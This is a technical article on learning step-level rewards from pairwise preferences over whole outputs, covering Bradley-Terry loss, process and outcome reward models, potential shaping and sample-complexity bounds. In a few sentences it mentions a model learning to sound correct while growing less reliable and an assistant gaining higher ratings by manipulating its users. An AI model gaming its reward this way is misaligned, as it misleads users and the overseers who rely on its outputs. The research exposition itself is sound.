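# Learning the value of intermediate steps from pairwise preferences over whole outputs

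## Whole-output comparisons and the value of a step

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from comparisons instead of numerical scores. A person looks at two complete outputs, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two solutions to a mathematics problem, and picks the better one. Sometimes a program makes the choice by checking which output ends in the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts a model to favour outputs like the preferred one. Each output has parts, such as movements, sentences or lines of working, but the preference applies only to the whole output. Working out which parts caused a good or bad result is called credit assignment. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the field that trains systems by rewarding what they do.

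Take a short arithmetic problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 18 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? Here are two solutions.

| Line | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 8 = 48 rolls | 6 × 8 = 48 rolls |
| 2 | 48 − 18 = 30 rolls left | 48 + 18 = 66 rolls left |
| 3 | 30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags | 66 ÷ 6 = 11 bags |

The annotator provides only a pairwise preference label, which marks A as better than B. A program that compared the final answers with the reference answer, 5, would produce the same label. A human reader can see that B goes wrong on line 2, but an algorithm with only the label could just as easily attribute the error to line 3. How far a large collection of such labels narrows down the possible errors is a separate mathematical question.

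### Why score the steps, and what it costs

Outputs have become so long that one score for the whole carries little information about any part. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes in) and a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that browse the web or repair software routinely pass 100,000. If training spreads the final score evenly, an early wrong tool call gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

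Step scores would sharpen that training signal. They would also help search, because a program could extend several partial solutions, score them, and drop the weak ones before finishing them. Step scores would help with oversight too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that a wrong answer is easy to filter out, but bad reasoning behind a right answer is not, and a student who reads that reasoning learns something false. They also caution that the written steps need not match the computation inside the model.

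None of this helps if the scores are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

The direct way to get step scores is to ask people for them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. In the main phase, they used only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on thirty test questions. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidate labellers and later discarded the training labels from four of the 21.

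Screening did not remove the disagreement. When Uesato and colleagues had raters judge solutions with correct final answers, the raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole reasoning was sound. Most such solutions are sound, so raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Qualified annotators are harder to find for harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark drawn largely from competition mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise, assigned three to five to each solution, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three annotators per solution on science and logic problems and discarded about 15% of the solutions.

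In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds to choose between two clips, each a second or two long. Such clips are much easier to judge than proofs, so this figure overstates the time saved by comparing whole outputs. Comparing two long proofs properly may mean reading both closely. The labels that take the least effort come from programs that check answers.

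### Policy, value and advantage

To define the value of a step, researchers treat writing as a sequence of decisions. The prefix is the prompt plus everything written so far. The writer repeatedly chooses a next step and adds it to the prefix until the output is complete. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next step given the prefix, so a language model is a policy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a step and gives zero reward until the last token, when a checker marks the answer. In the baker example, it is simpler to treat each line as a step. The final reward is 1 if the answer is 5 and 0 otherwise.

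The value of a prefix, written $V(s)$, is the final reward to expect if the policy carries on from there. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is just the probability of ending with the right answer. The advantage of a step $a$ is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward after taking step $a$ at prefix $s$. Adding a line to a text has no random side effects, so $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the longer prefix, and the advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it.

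Suppose that after line 1 the policy writes the correct second line with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. From the correct line it finishes successfully 95% of the time. From the wrong line it succeeds 10% of the time, because it occasionally notices the slip. Then the value after line 1 is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78.$$

Suppose also that the value of the bare problem is 0.71. The rest follows by subtraction.

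| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 (both) | 0.71 | 0.78 | +0.07 |
| Line 2 of A | 0.78 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| Line 3 of A | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| Line 2 of B | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.68 |
| Line 3 of B | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The advantages in A add up to 0.29, the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.71. Those in B add up to −0.71. The sum always equals the final reward minus the starting value because the intermediate values cancel, so the advantages divide the difference between the actual and expected reward among the steps. In B, nearly all of that difference falls on line 2, where a human would put it.

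In real solutions, too, a few steps tend to account for most of the change in the chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated each step's effect on that chance in competition problems by sampling continuations and checking their answers, and found that most steps had very little effect.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The annotator's label contains none of these numbers. To learn from it, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Give each complete output a score $s$. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is then

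$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. When the annotator has chosen A, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big).$$

If the current scores are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the gap is 0.5, the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If the gap widens to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

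The loss is contrastive because it depends only on the gap $m$ between A's score and B's, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)$ times the gradient of $m$, so every update raises A relative to B. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes updates large when the model ranks the pair wrongly (0.95 at a gap of −3) and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin (0.05 at a gap of 3). Ordinary classification training instead moves A towards "right" and B towards "wrong" separately.

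Christiano and colleagues applied this loss to human comparisons of clips. When a contractor called two clips equally good, they set the target probability to one half. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the gap, so a careless click cannot produce a very large loss.

Steps enter only when a method specifies how to build $s(A)$ from parts. Christiano and colleagues made it a sum of rewards, one for each moment of the clip, and other methods build it from advantages or from a language model's own token probabilities. That choice is an assumption, and the label is not a direct test of it.

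### Three things called step quality

The phrase "a good step" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that the step is correct, that the chance of success after it is high (value), or that the step raised that chance (advantage). All three agree in solution A, but they can easily differ.

A correct step can have low value. If a weaker policy continues from line 2 of A, 48 − 18 = 30, and gets the division wrong nine times in ten, the value of that line drops from 0.95 to 0.10. The line is still correct, because correctness depends only on the text, but its value also depends on the policy that finishes the solution.

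A third solution could copy B's faulty second line and then recover: "Selling removes rolls, so 48 − 18 = 30. That makes 5 bags." An outcome label, which marks the whole output right or wrong, would mark this solution right because its answer is right. Under the original policy, the faulty line still has an advantage of −0.68, and the correction has an advantage of +0.85.

Models also reach right answers without correcting their mistakes. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer of 12.

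Whether a step is correct can also be unclear. Line 3 of B is correct arithmetic (66 ÷ 6 is 11) but does not help reach the answer. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of any step after the first error as ambiguous, so their annotators mark only the earliest mistake. Human step labels also partly reflect progress, since the instructions for PRM800K reserved "positive" for sound steps that move towards the solution and used "neutral" for sound steps that do not.

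The two standard kinds of reward model are based on these meanings. An outcome reward model scores a complete output, typically by predicting whether its answer is right. A process reward model scores each step, but what the score means varies from paper to paper. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" for a model of step correctness and notes that other work uses it for a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses it in the second sense, defining a step's quality as the probability that the prefix leads to a correct answer. Outcome models can also score partial solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final result after every step, so its score halfway through a solution estimates value.

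The right meaning to target depends on the job. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, want a model that finds mistakes. They argue that a step's correctness should be a fixed fact and that estimates of future success add noise to it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, want more correct final answers, and argue for advantage. In their example, a search compares two steps. One follows a promising prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while the other follows a poor prefix and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step, because value combines the step's effect with the quality of the prefix.

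Setlur and colleagues also argue that the advantage should come from a different policy than the one being trained. Standard reinforcement learning already uses the policy's own advantages, so adding them as a reward contributes nothing new. A very strong policy doesn't help either, because it recovers from almost any step, which leaves nearly every step with an advantage of zero.

### Where the supervision starts

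Many methods that produce step scores use more than a label on the whole output. Some use human step labels, as Lightman and colleagues did in the experiment for which they collected PRM800K. Others use pairs of steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses PRM800K's human labels to pair correct steps with incorrect ones that follow the same prefix. In the baker problem, that would mean comparing "48 − 18 = 30" with "48 + 18 = 66" after the shared first line. The loss has the same Bradley-Terry form, but the label applies specifically to line 2, so most of the credit assignment is done before training begins.

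Sampling continuations is the popular automatic substitute. A model writes $K$ endings from each prefix, and a program checks their answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways to turn the results into a label. The soft label is the fraction of endings that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any ending succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The hard label is supposed to indicate whether a step is correct, but the baker example shows that it can often be wrong. B's wrong second line has a value of 0.10. With eight endings, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, so the wrong line usually gets marked correct. The correct line also has a value of 0.10 under the weaker policy, and gets marked wrong 43% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) attributes this noise to the labels measuring what the completing model can do from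 a step rather than whether the step is right. The procedure also requires roughly 22,000 generated tokens per solution with eight endings per step, based on the averages in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) of about nine steps per solution and 625 tokens per full ending.

Learning from whole-output labels requires neither step-level annotators nor extra sampling, but the algorithm has to find the bad step, usually among many good ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. The collection method exaggerates this difference, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately picked convincing solutions with wrong answers and, for most of the data, stopped labelling at the first mistake. Even so, a rejected solution can consist mostly of good steps.

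### Human preferences and checked answers

A pairwise label can come from a person's judgement, a simulated judge or an answer check. An answer check labels an output with a right answer as preferred over one with a wrong answer. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for all three kinds of label, though they carry different information.

People can judge outputs even when there is no correct answer to check them against. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, without a formula for a good backflip. (For their benchmark tasks, they also used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.) A person can also rank two right solutions or two wrong ones, and can prefer a solution reached by sound reasoning to one reached by luck.

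Checking only the final answer misses errors in the reasoning, and this matters more as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of solutions to competition problems from MATH, and 51.8% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. At Olympiad level, an output "preferred" for its answer alone therefore has about an even chance of containing a mistake, and a method that credits its steps will also credit the mistake.

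A human preference only ranks outputs relative to each other, so "A is better than B" can hold when both are wrong, whereas checking the answers settles whether either is right. People are also slow and inconsistent, while a program can mark a thousand continuations of the same prefix by the same standard. This repeatability makes value easy to estimate in mathematics. When the reward is a person's opinion, nobody can ask for it at every prefix, so a learned model has to predict it instead.

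Uesato and colleagues suggest judging work by its outcome where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and by its process elsewhere. They also expect outcome and process judgments to agree more closely in mathematics than in most fields, because a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, a bad step may improve the result. For example, an assistant may get higher ratings by manipulating its users. Most of the language-model evidence on recovering step scores comes from mathematics with checked answers, so it may be a poor guide to what human preferences would yield.

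## What comparisons of whole outputs can reveal about their steps

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model scores each solution by adding up its step rewards, and solution A outscores solution B by 2. The model then predicts that annotators prefer A 88% of the time, because $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. The margin could come from two good steps in A, worth 1 each, or from one bad step in B, worth −2, with all other steps worth zero. Both explanations give the same prediction and therefore the same loss, about 0.13 when the label prefers A.

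Training doesn't determine which of the two explanations is right. With a summed score, the loss is equally sensitive to every step reward in A and, in the opposite direction, to every step reward in B. If each line of the baker solutions had its own adjustable reward starting at zero, training would reach a margin of 2 by giving 0.5 to each of A's last two lines and −0.5 to each of B's. This third explanation spreads the credit evenly but has no other advantage over the first two.

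A and B share line 1, so its reward appears in both totals and cancels in the difference. A comparison therefore gives information only about the steps after the two outputs diverge.

Pairs that diverge at different points therefore test different steps. If solution A′ copies A's first two lines and ends with "30 ÷ 6 = 6 bags", the margin between A and A′ comes only from their third lines. A and B diverge one line earlier, so their margin covers lines 2 and 3. Subtracting one margin from the other doesn't isolate line 2, because B's third line follows a different second line and may deserve a different reward. It helps more to compare dozens of solutions that begin with A's first two lines against dozens that begin with B's. If the first group nearly always wins, line 2 made the difference, at least for whoever wrote the endings.

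Comparisons can isolate the value of particular steps more easily in robotics than in text. Two robots can take different routes to the same position and then move identically. Their later movements then cancel too, so the comparison depends only on where the routes differ. Once two texts differ, their later steps need not cancel, even if the words are identical, because the prefix at each step includes everything written so far.

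### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity remains however many pairs are collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged. For comparisons of complete trajectories (full sequences of states and actions, such as whole solutions), these changes are mainly potential shaping, a method Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 that moves reward between steps.

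Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each prefix a number, called its potential. Then add to each step's reward the potential after the step and subtract the potential before it:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix after step $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the potentials in the middle of an output cancel when the steps are added up, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished output, the total rewards of all outputs from the same prompt shift by the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change.

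The baker problem shows how much freedom this leaves. The table gives three sets of step rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

| Step | Reward for the answer only | Advantages | Faulty line praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 (both) | 0 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Line 2 of A | 0 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Line 3 of A | 1 | +0.05 | 1 |
| Line 2 of B | 0 | −0.68 | +5 |
| Line 3 of B | 0 | −0.10 | −5 |
| Total for A | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
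| Total for B | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

A beats B by 1 in every column, so all three predict that A wins 73% of the time. The advantages come from setting $\Phi$ to the value of each unfinished prefix. The last column comes from setting $\Phi$ to 5 for the prefix that ends in B's faulty line and to zero everywhere else. This gives the mistake the highest score of any step in either solution, then cancels that credit on the next line. The solution that copies the faulty line and recovers would get +5 for the mistake and −4 for the correction. These sum to 1, the correct total for a right answer, so comparisons with that solution wouldn't reveal the misplaced credit either.

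Skalse and colleagues proved that if a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, plus arbitrary changes to steps that no trajectory can reach. All the theorems in this section use a formula as the judge, so none of these results depends on labels from people.

Comparisons of fragments reveal far more about the rewards of individual steps than comparisons of whole outputs do. If the judge compares every possible pair of fragments, of any length and from any starting point, the data determine the reward of every possible step, because the pairs include each single step against an empty fragment, and that comparison depends only on the step's reward. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to contractors were fragments of equal length, so they reveal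 more than whole outputs but less than all possible fragments. Potential shaping would change the totals of clips that start and end in different places, so comparing clips can detect most of it. Comparing clips can't detect a constant added to every step's reward, because it changes the total of every clip by the same amount.

Noise in the judgements can make them more informative. If a judge prefers output A to output B 88% of the time, that frequency gives the size of the gap in reward as well as its direction. A judge who never makes mistakes gives only the direction, so doubling every reward would not change any of that judge's choices. Skalse and colleagues point out that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

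Answer checking produces noiseless labels, because a right answer always beats a wrong one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on such pairs can always lower its loss by widening the margin between their scores, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops and how the model is constrained. The gap doesn't have to be estimated, though, if the checker's results are used as the totals, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

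### What unlimited comparisons settle

The theorem for complete trajectories assumes a discount factor below 1 and trajectories that never end, and neither assumption fits a solution of three lines. For outputs of finite length from one prompt, without discounting, a direct argument is short. Write $G(y)$ for the total reward of a complete output $y$. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = G(y) - G(y').$$

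With unlimited labels, the preference frequencies become exact, and so do the differences on the right. Every total is then known up to an additive constant $c$ shared by all outputs from the prompt.

Now fix a policy $\pi$, so that each prefix has a value:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[G(y)\big].$$

Adding $c$ to every total adds $c$ to every value, and it cancels in the advantage:

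$$A_\pi(s,a) = \big(V_\pi(s') + c\big) - \big(V_\pi(s) + c\big) = V_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s).$$

For a given policy, the comparisons therefore determine every advantage but not the step rewards. For example, if solutions have three lines with two options for each line, there are 8 complete solutions and 14 steps that need a reward, since the same words after a different prefix count as a different step. Comparisons supply 7 independent differences, which leaves 7 numbers free: the shared constant and one potential for each of the 6 unfinished prefixes that extend the prompt.

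A method can still produce a unique set of step rewards by adding a rule. Direct preference optimization, for instance, builds rewards from a language model's token probabilities, which must sum to 1 at every prefix. This requirement singles out one way to split the total reward among steps. A reward model that uses the same parameters for all problems imposes a weaker constraint. If thousands of losing solutions contain the same mistake, such as adding instead of subtracting, with many different lines after it, giving that mistake a low score is a simple way to fit the data, though the labels alone would permit other splits.

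A step's advantage depends heavily on the policy, even when the solutions and labels stay the same. Suppose the weaker policy, which gets the division wrong nine times in ten, writes the same second lines with the same probabilities and never recovers from the wrong one. The value after line 1 falls to 0.08 and the value after A's second line to 0.10. The advantage of A's second line then falls from +0.17 to +0.02, and that of the correct division rises from +0.05 to +0.90. The advantage of B's faulty line goes from −0.68 to −0.08.

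Advantages are enough for improving a policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that using any fixed policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. This is because the advantages along an output add up, on average, to the expected reward of the policy being trained minus that of the fixed policy, which is constant. Jia and colleagues also constructed a problem in which using the value after each step as the reward leads to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. Values can fail as step rewards because adding them up counts the same expected reward repeatedly. In the baker problem, a solution that restated "30 rolls left" on an extra line would earn another 0.95.

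Advantages work less well for finding mistakes. They miss errors that the policy reliably repairs. When solutions are scored by checking their answers, they also miss errors that don't change the answer, like the one in the face-mask solution. Human judges who read the working could lower such a solution's total, but the mistake's advantage would still depend on how the policy continues.

All this assumes that the preference model is correct, and even small errors in it matter. If people choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and a method ignores this, it will estimate a true margin of 1 as 0.89 and a true margin of 5 as 2.8. Because large margins shrink much more than small ones, the recovered totals no longer differ from the true totals by only a constant, and the advantages are distorted. Judges may also compare something other than summed reward, such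 as regret, for which Knox and colleagues give separate identifiability proofs.

The argument also requires that every output the policy might write appear in the comparisons, with enough labels on each pair to estimate how often one output is preferred to the other. A solution with nine steps and ten plausible options at each step has a billion versions. Real datasets contain a handful of solutions per problem, usually with one label per pair.

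### Learning from a finite dataset

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision (labels on whole outputs) does not need vastly more examples than process supervision (labels on steps). In their setup, the learner is given a fixed dataset of trajectories, each with its total reward, and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose step rewards, summed over each trajectory, best match the observed totals in squared error. It can then add these estimated step rewards to the dataset and use any algorithm that expects step-level data.

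Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted step rewards. For trajectories of $H$ steps and a dataset of $n$ trajectories, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\lesssim$ hides constants and the confidence level. Rearranged, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows at most as $H^3$. This is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means, and it is a generous allowance. Ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many trajectories without violating the bound.

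The important quantity is the coverage coefficient $C$, the largest ratio of how often the policy of interest takes a given action in a given state to how often the policy that collected the data does. For example, a robot passes through 20 rooms and goes left or right around a table in each. The policy that collected the data chooses each side equally often, and the new policy goes left 90% of the time. If the state is just the room number, the largest ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. For the complete route that goes left every time, the ratio is $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. Earlier analyses of learning from whole trajectories generally relied on the ratio for a whole trajectory, but the theorem needs only the ratio for single actions.

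The proof has to rule out a fitted reward whose errors cancel in the dataset but not under a new policy. The reward might be too high early in a trajectory and too low later, and a new policy could combine the early part of one trajectory with the late part of another. But if a state appears often in the data, the dataset already contains many such combinations, because what happens after the state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. If the accumulated error varied between routes into the state, the later errors couldn't offset it every time, and the totals would fit badly. So if the totals fit well, the accumulated error must be nearly the same for all routes into a state that appears often. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there.

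An accumulated error that depends only on the state is a potential, so the fitted rewards can differ from the true rewards by potential shaping even when the theorem applies. The guarantee covers only a policy's overall performance, and a learner could satisfy it while assigning the wrong rewards to individual steps, much like the last column of the baker table.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise preferences by replacing squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss. This multiplies the error bound by $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. Raising $V$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs needed to guarantee the same error by about 27,000. They attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model itself. Large differences in reward are hard to measure under this model. The output with the higher reward is preferred 99.75% of the time when the rewards differ by 6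 and 99.91% of the time when they differ by 7, so telling these differences apart takes many labels.

A more serious limitation applies to language models. When the state is the whole text so far, only one route leads to each prefix, so the ratio for the last token is the ratio for the entire output. For a writer who makes 20 choices between two phrasings, the coefficient is 127,000, compared with 1.8 for the robot. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories in this setting. Process supervision's guarantees depend on the same coefficient, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use for long outputs.

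Similar results hold when the learner collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that explores using only total rewards. The number of samples it needs again grows as $H^3$ times a coverage coefficient. A version that uses only pairwise preferences has the same guarantee, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the preference model. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck and never gather the data that would correct the model. The algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together.

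### Lower bounds for outcome supervision

Chen and colleagues also built a family of two-step problems in which step rewards make learning much easier. The learner knows exactly how actions lead to states and must learn a reward with $d$ parameters. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with a reward for each step, but exponentially in $d$ with only the total. This is compatible with their positive result, since coverage in these problems must be very poor. It shows that learning from totals can be hard even when outputs are short, if the reward has a complicated form.

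Another lower bound depends on the number of steps. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) states that outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as process supervision for reasoning chains of $n$ steps, which would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The task is to learn a verifier, a program that decides whether a chain reaches the right answer. The main assumption, "chain non-redundancy", is that the set of possible chain generators includes two that produce the same distribution of final answers but different intermediate steps. Most realistic sets of language models would satisfy it.

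Even if this bound is correct, it doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Guo notes that the theorem allows the amount of data needed for outcome supervision to grow as a power of the length, and $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. Guo also notes that the two results measure different things, the quality of a policy and the accuracy of a verifier.

The proof, however, doesn't establish the bound. It has two parts, an upper limit on the verifier's error with process supervision and a lower limit with outcome supervision. For $T$ training examples, and leaving out a factor common to both, these are

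$$\text{process error} \le \frac{n \ln (T/n)}{T}, \qquad \text{outcome error} \ge \frac{n \ln T}{T}.$$

Both contain the same factor of $n$, which cancels, leaving a ratio of $\ln T / \ln(T/n)$. With $n = 20$ steps and $T = 10{,}000$ examples, the ratio is about 1.5, so the claimed factor of 6.7 doesn't follow. The thesis's longer proof, in an appendix, derives even less. It concludes only that the outcome error is at least $1/\log T$ times the process error, up to constants, which allows outcome supervision to be as good as process supervision or better.

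The argument also doesn't match the task. The proof concerns how many examples it takes to tell apart $n$ generators that are equally successful overall but each unusually error-prone at a different step. A step-scoring method has to find the weak step, but a verifier that only decides whether a chain reaches the right answer doesn't.

On competition problems from MATH, Guo found that outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as step supervision to reach a verifier error of 15%. The step-scoring model learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The formula $n/\ln n$ predicts a ratio of 5.4 for the average chain of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after a correction for label noise. The result is reasonable evidence that human step labels save data at that length. But a single average length can't show whether the saving grows as $n/\ln n$, grows in some other way, or stays constant as chains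 get longer.

The case that longer chains require more examples is stronger when the learner doesn't see the working. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that must reproduce a step-by-step process and receives either the full chain or only the final answer. It shows that the number of examples must often grow with the length of the chain if the learner sees only the answer, but need not if it sees the full chain. Preference learning lies between these cases, because the learner can read both outputs in full and lacks only judgements of their steps.

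The most pessimistic finding comes from Emadi (2026). *The Critical Horizon* treats reasoning chains and factory production lines as the same problem and bounds the number of final results needed to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. Its central assumption is that each later step blurs the difference, so that at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical signal survives it. The number of results needed then grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. With $\eta = 0.9$, an initial signal of 0.1 and a combined error rate of 10%, the bound is about 23 results for a step 10 steps from the end, 1,600 at 50 steps and 305,000 at 100 steps. Emadi places this outside the setting of Jia and colleagues because the coverage coefficient also grows exponentially.

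Whether real reasoning blurs signals like this depends on the mistake. If later steps erase nearly all trace of an error, the error hardly affects the final result, so a policy trained on outcomes loses little by missing it, though a person checking the reasoning would still want to find it. B's faulty line harms the result far more and is easy to detect from a few dozen endings.

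## Summing a reward over steps: simulated robots, Atari games and text

A simulated robot passes through similar positions thousands of times, so comparisons of its behaviour can reveal a good deal about individual movements. Christiano and colleagues took advantage of this by training a neural network that takes the agent's observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at each time step $t$ and outputs a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. A clip's score is the sum of these rewards, $\sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$, and they trained the network with the Bradley-Terry loss. A robot clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, so each label trained dozens of step rewards at once.

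### Training the reward and the agent together

Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises the task, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the sum of the rewards predicted by the reward network. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The reward network trains on the answers collected so far, and the agent switches to the updated rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They asked people about the pairs on which the three networks disagreed most, although random pairs worked better in some tasks.

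They also removed other clues to the goal. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score. Robot episodes normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so they gave all episodes a fixed length. A constant added to every step's reward, which clip comparisons cannot detect, is then harmless too. If falling ended the episode, a negative constant would reward the robot for falling early.

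On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task typically worked almost as well as 700 from a simulated judge that had access to the true reward. The human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient. Agents trained with 700 simulated comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The human results are less certain because they come from one run per task, while the simulated results come from five.

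With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to any behaviour usually followed by high reward. If so, the step rewards had become partly like values. That would make learning easier, but a movement's high score would not necessarily match its true reward.

Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but did not catch up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress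 towards overtaking a car and the score counts only completed passes. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

In one further test, all the comparisons came from the start of training, and the reward network learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Another test replaced clips with single frames in the robotics tasks, which made each label much less useful. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, because the algorithm had to work out which frames mattered.

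### What the sum assumes

Adding up rewards assumes that each moment contributes the same amount whatever else happens in the clip. A person may feel that a fall ruins an otherwise good run, but in the sum the fall only lowers the total by a fixed amount. The same moments in a different order also give the same total. The reward depends only on the current observation and action, or on the last four frames in Atari, so two identical moments get the same reward however the agent reached them.

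Much of the credit assignment comes from this last assumption, because it lets movements shared by both sides of a comparison cancel. For example, if one side has two good strides and the other has a stumble and a good stride, one good stride cancels from each side, leaving a comparison between a good stride and a stumble.

Christiano and colleagues gave the human raters instructions that made their judgements fit the assumptions better: to judge only what they saw in the clip and, in Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Other instructions were less obviously compatible with a sum of rewards over steps. In Reacher, where a robot arm must reach a target, raters were to prefer a steady middle distance to being near for half the clip and far for the other half. A sum can express this preference if the penalty at each step is the square of the distance, since distances of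 1 and 5 then give a total penalty of 26, while two distances of 3 give 18. For the one-legged Hopper, raters were to judge first by movement to the right and use height only to break ties. A sum can approximate that rule by giving height a very small weight.

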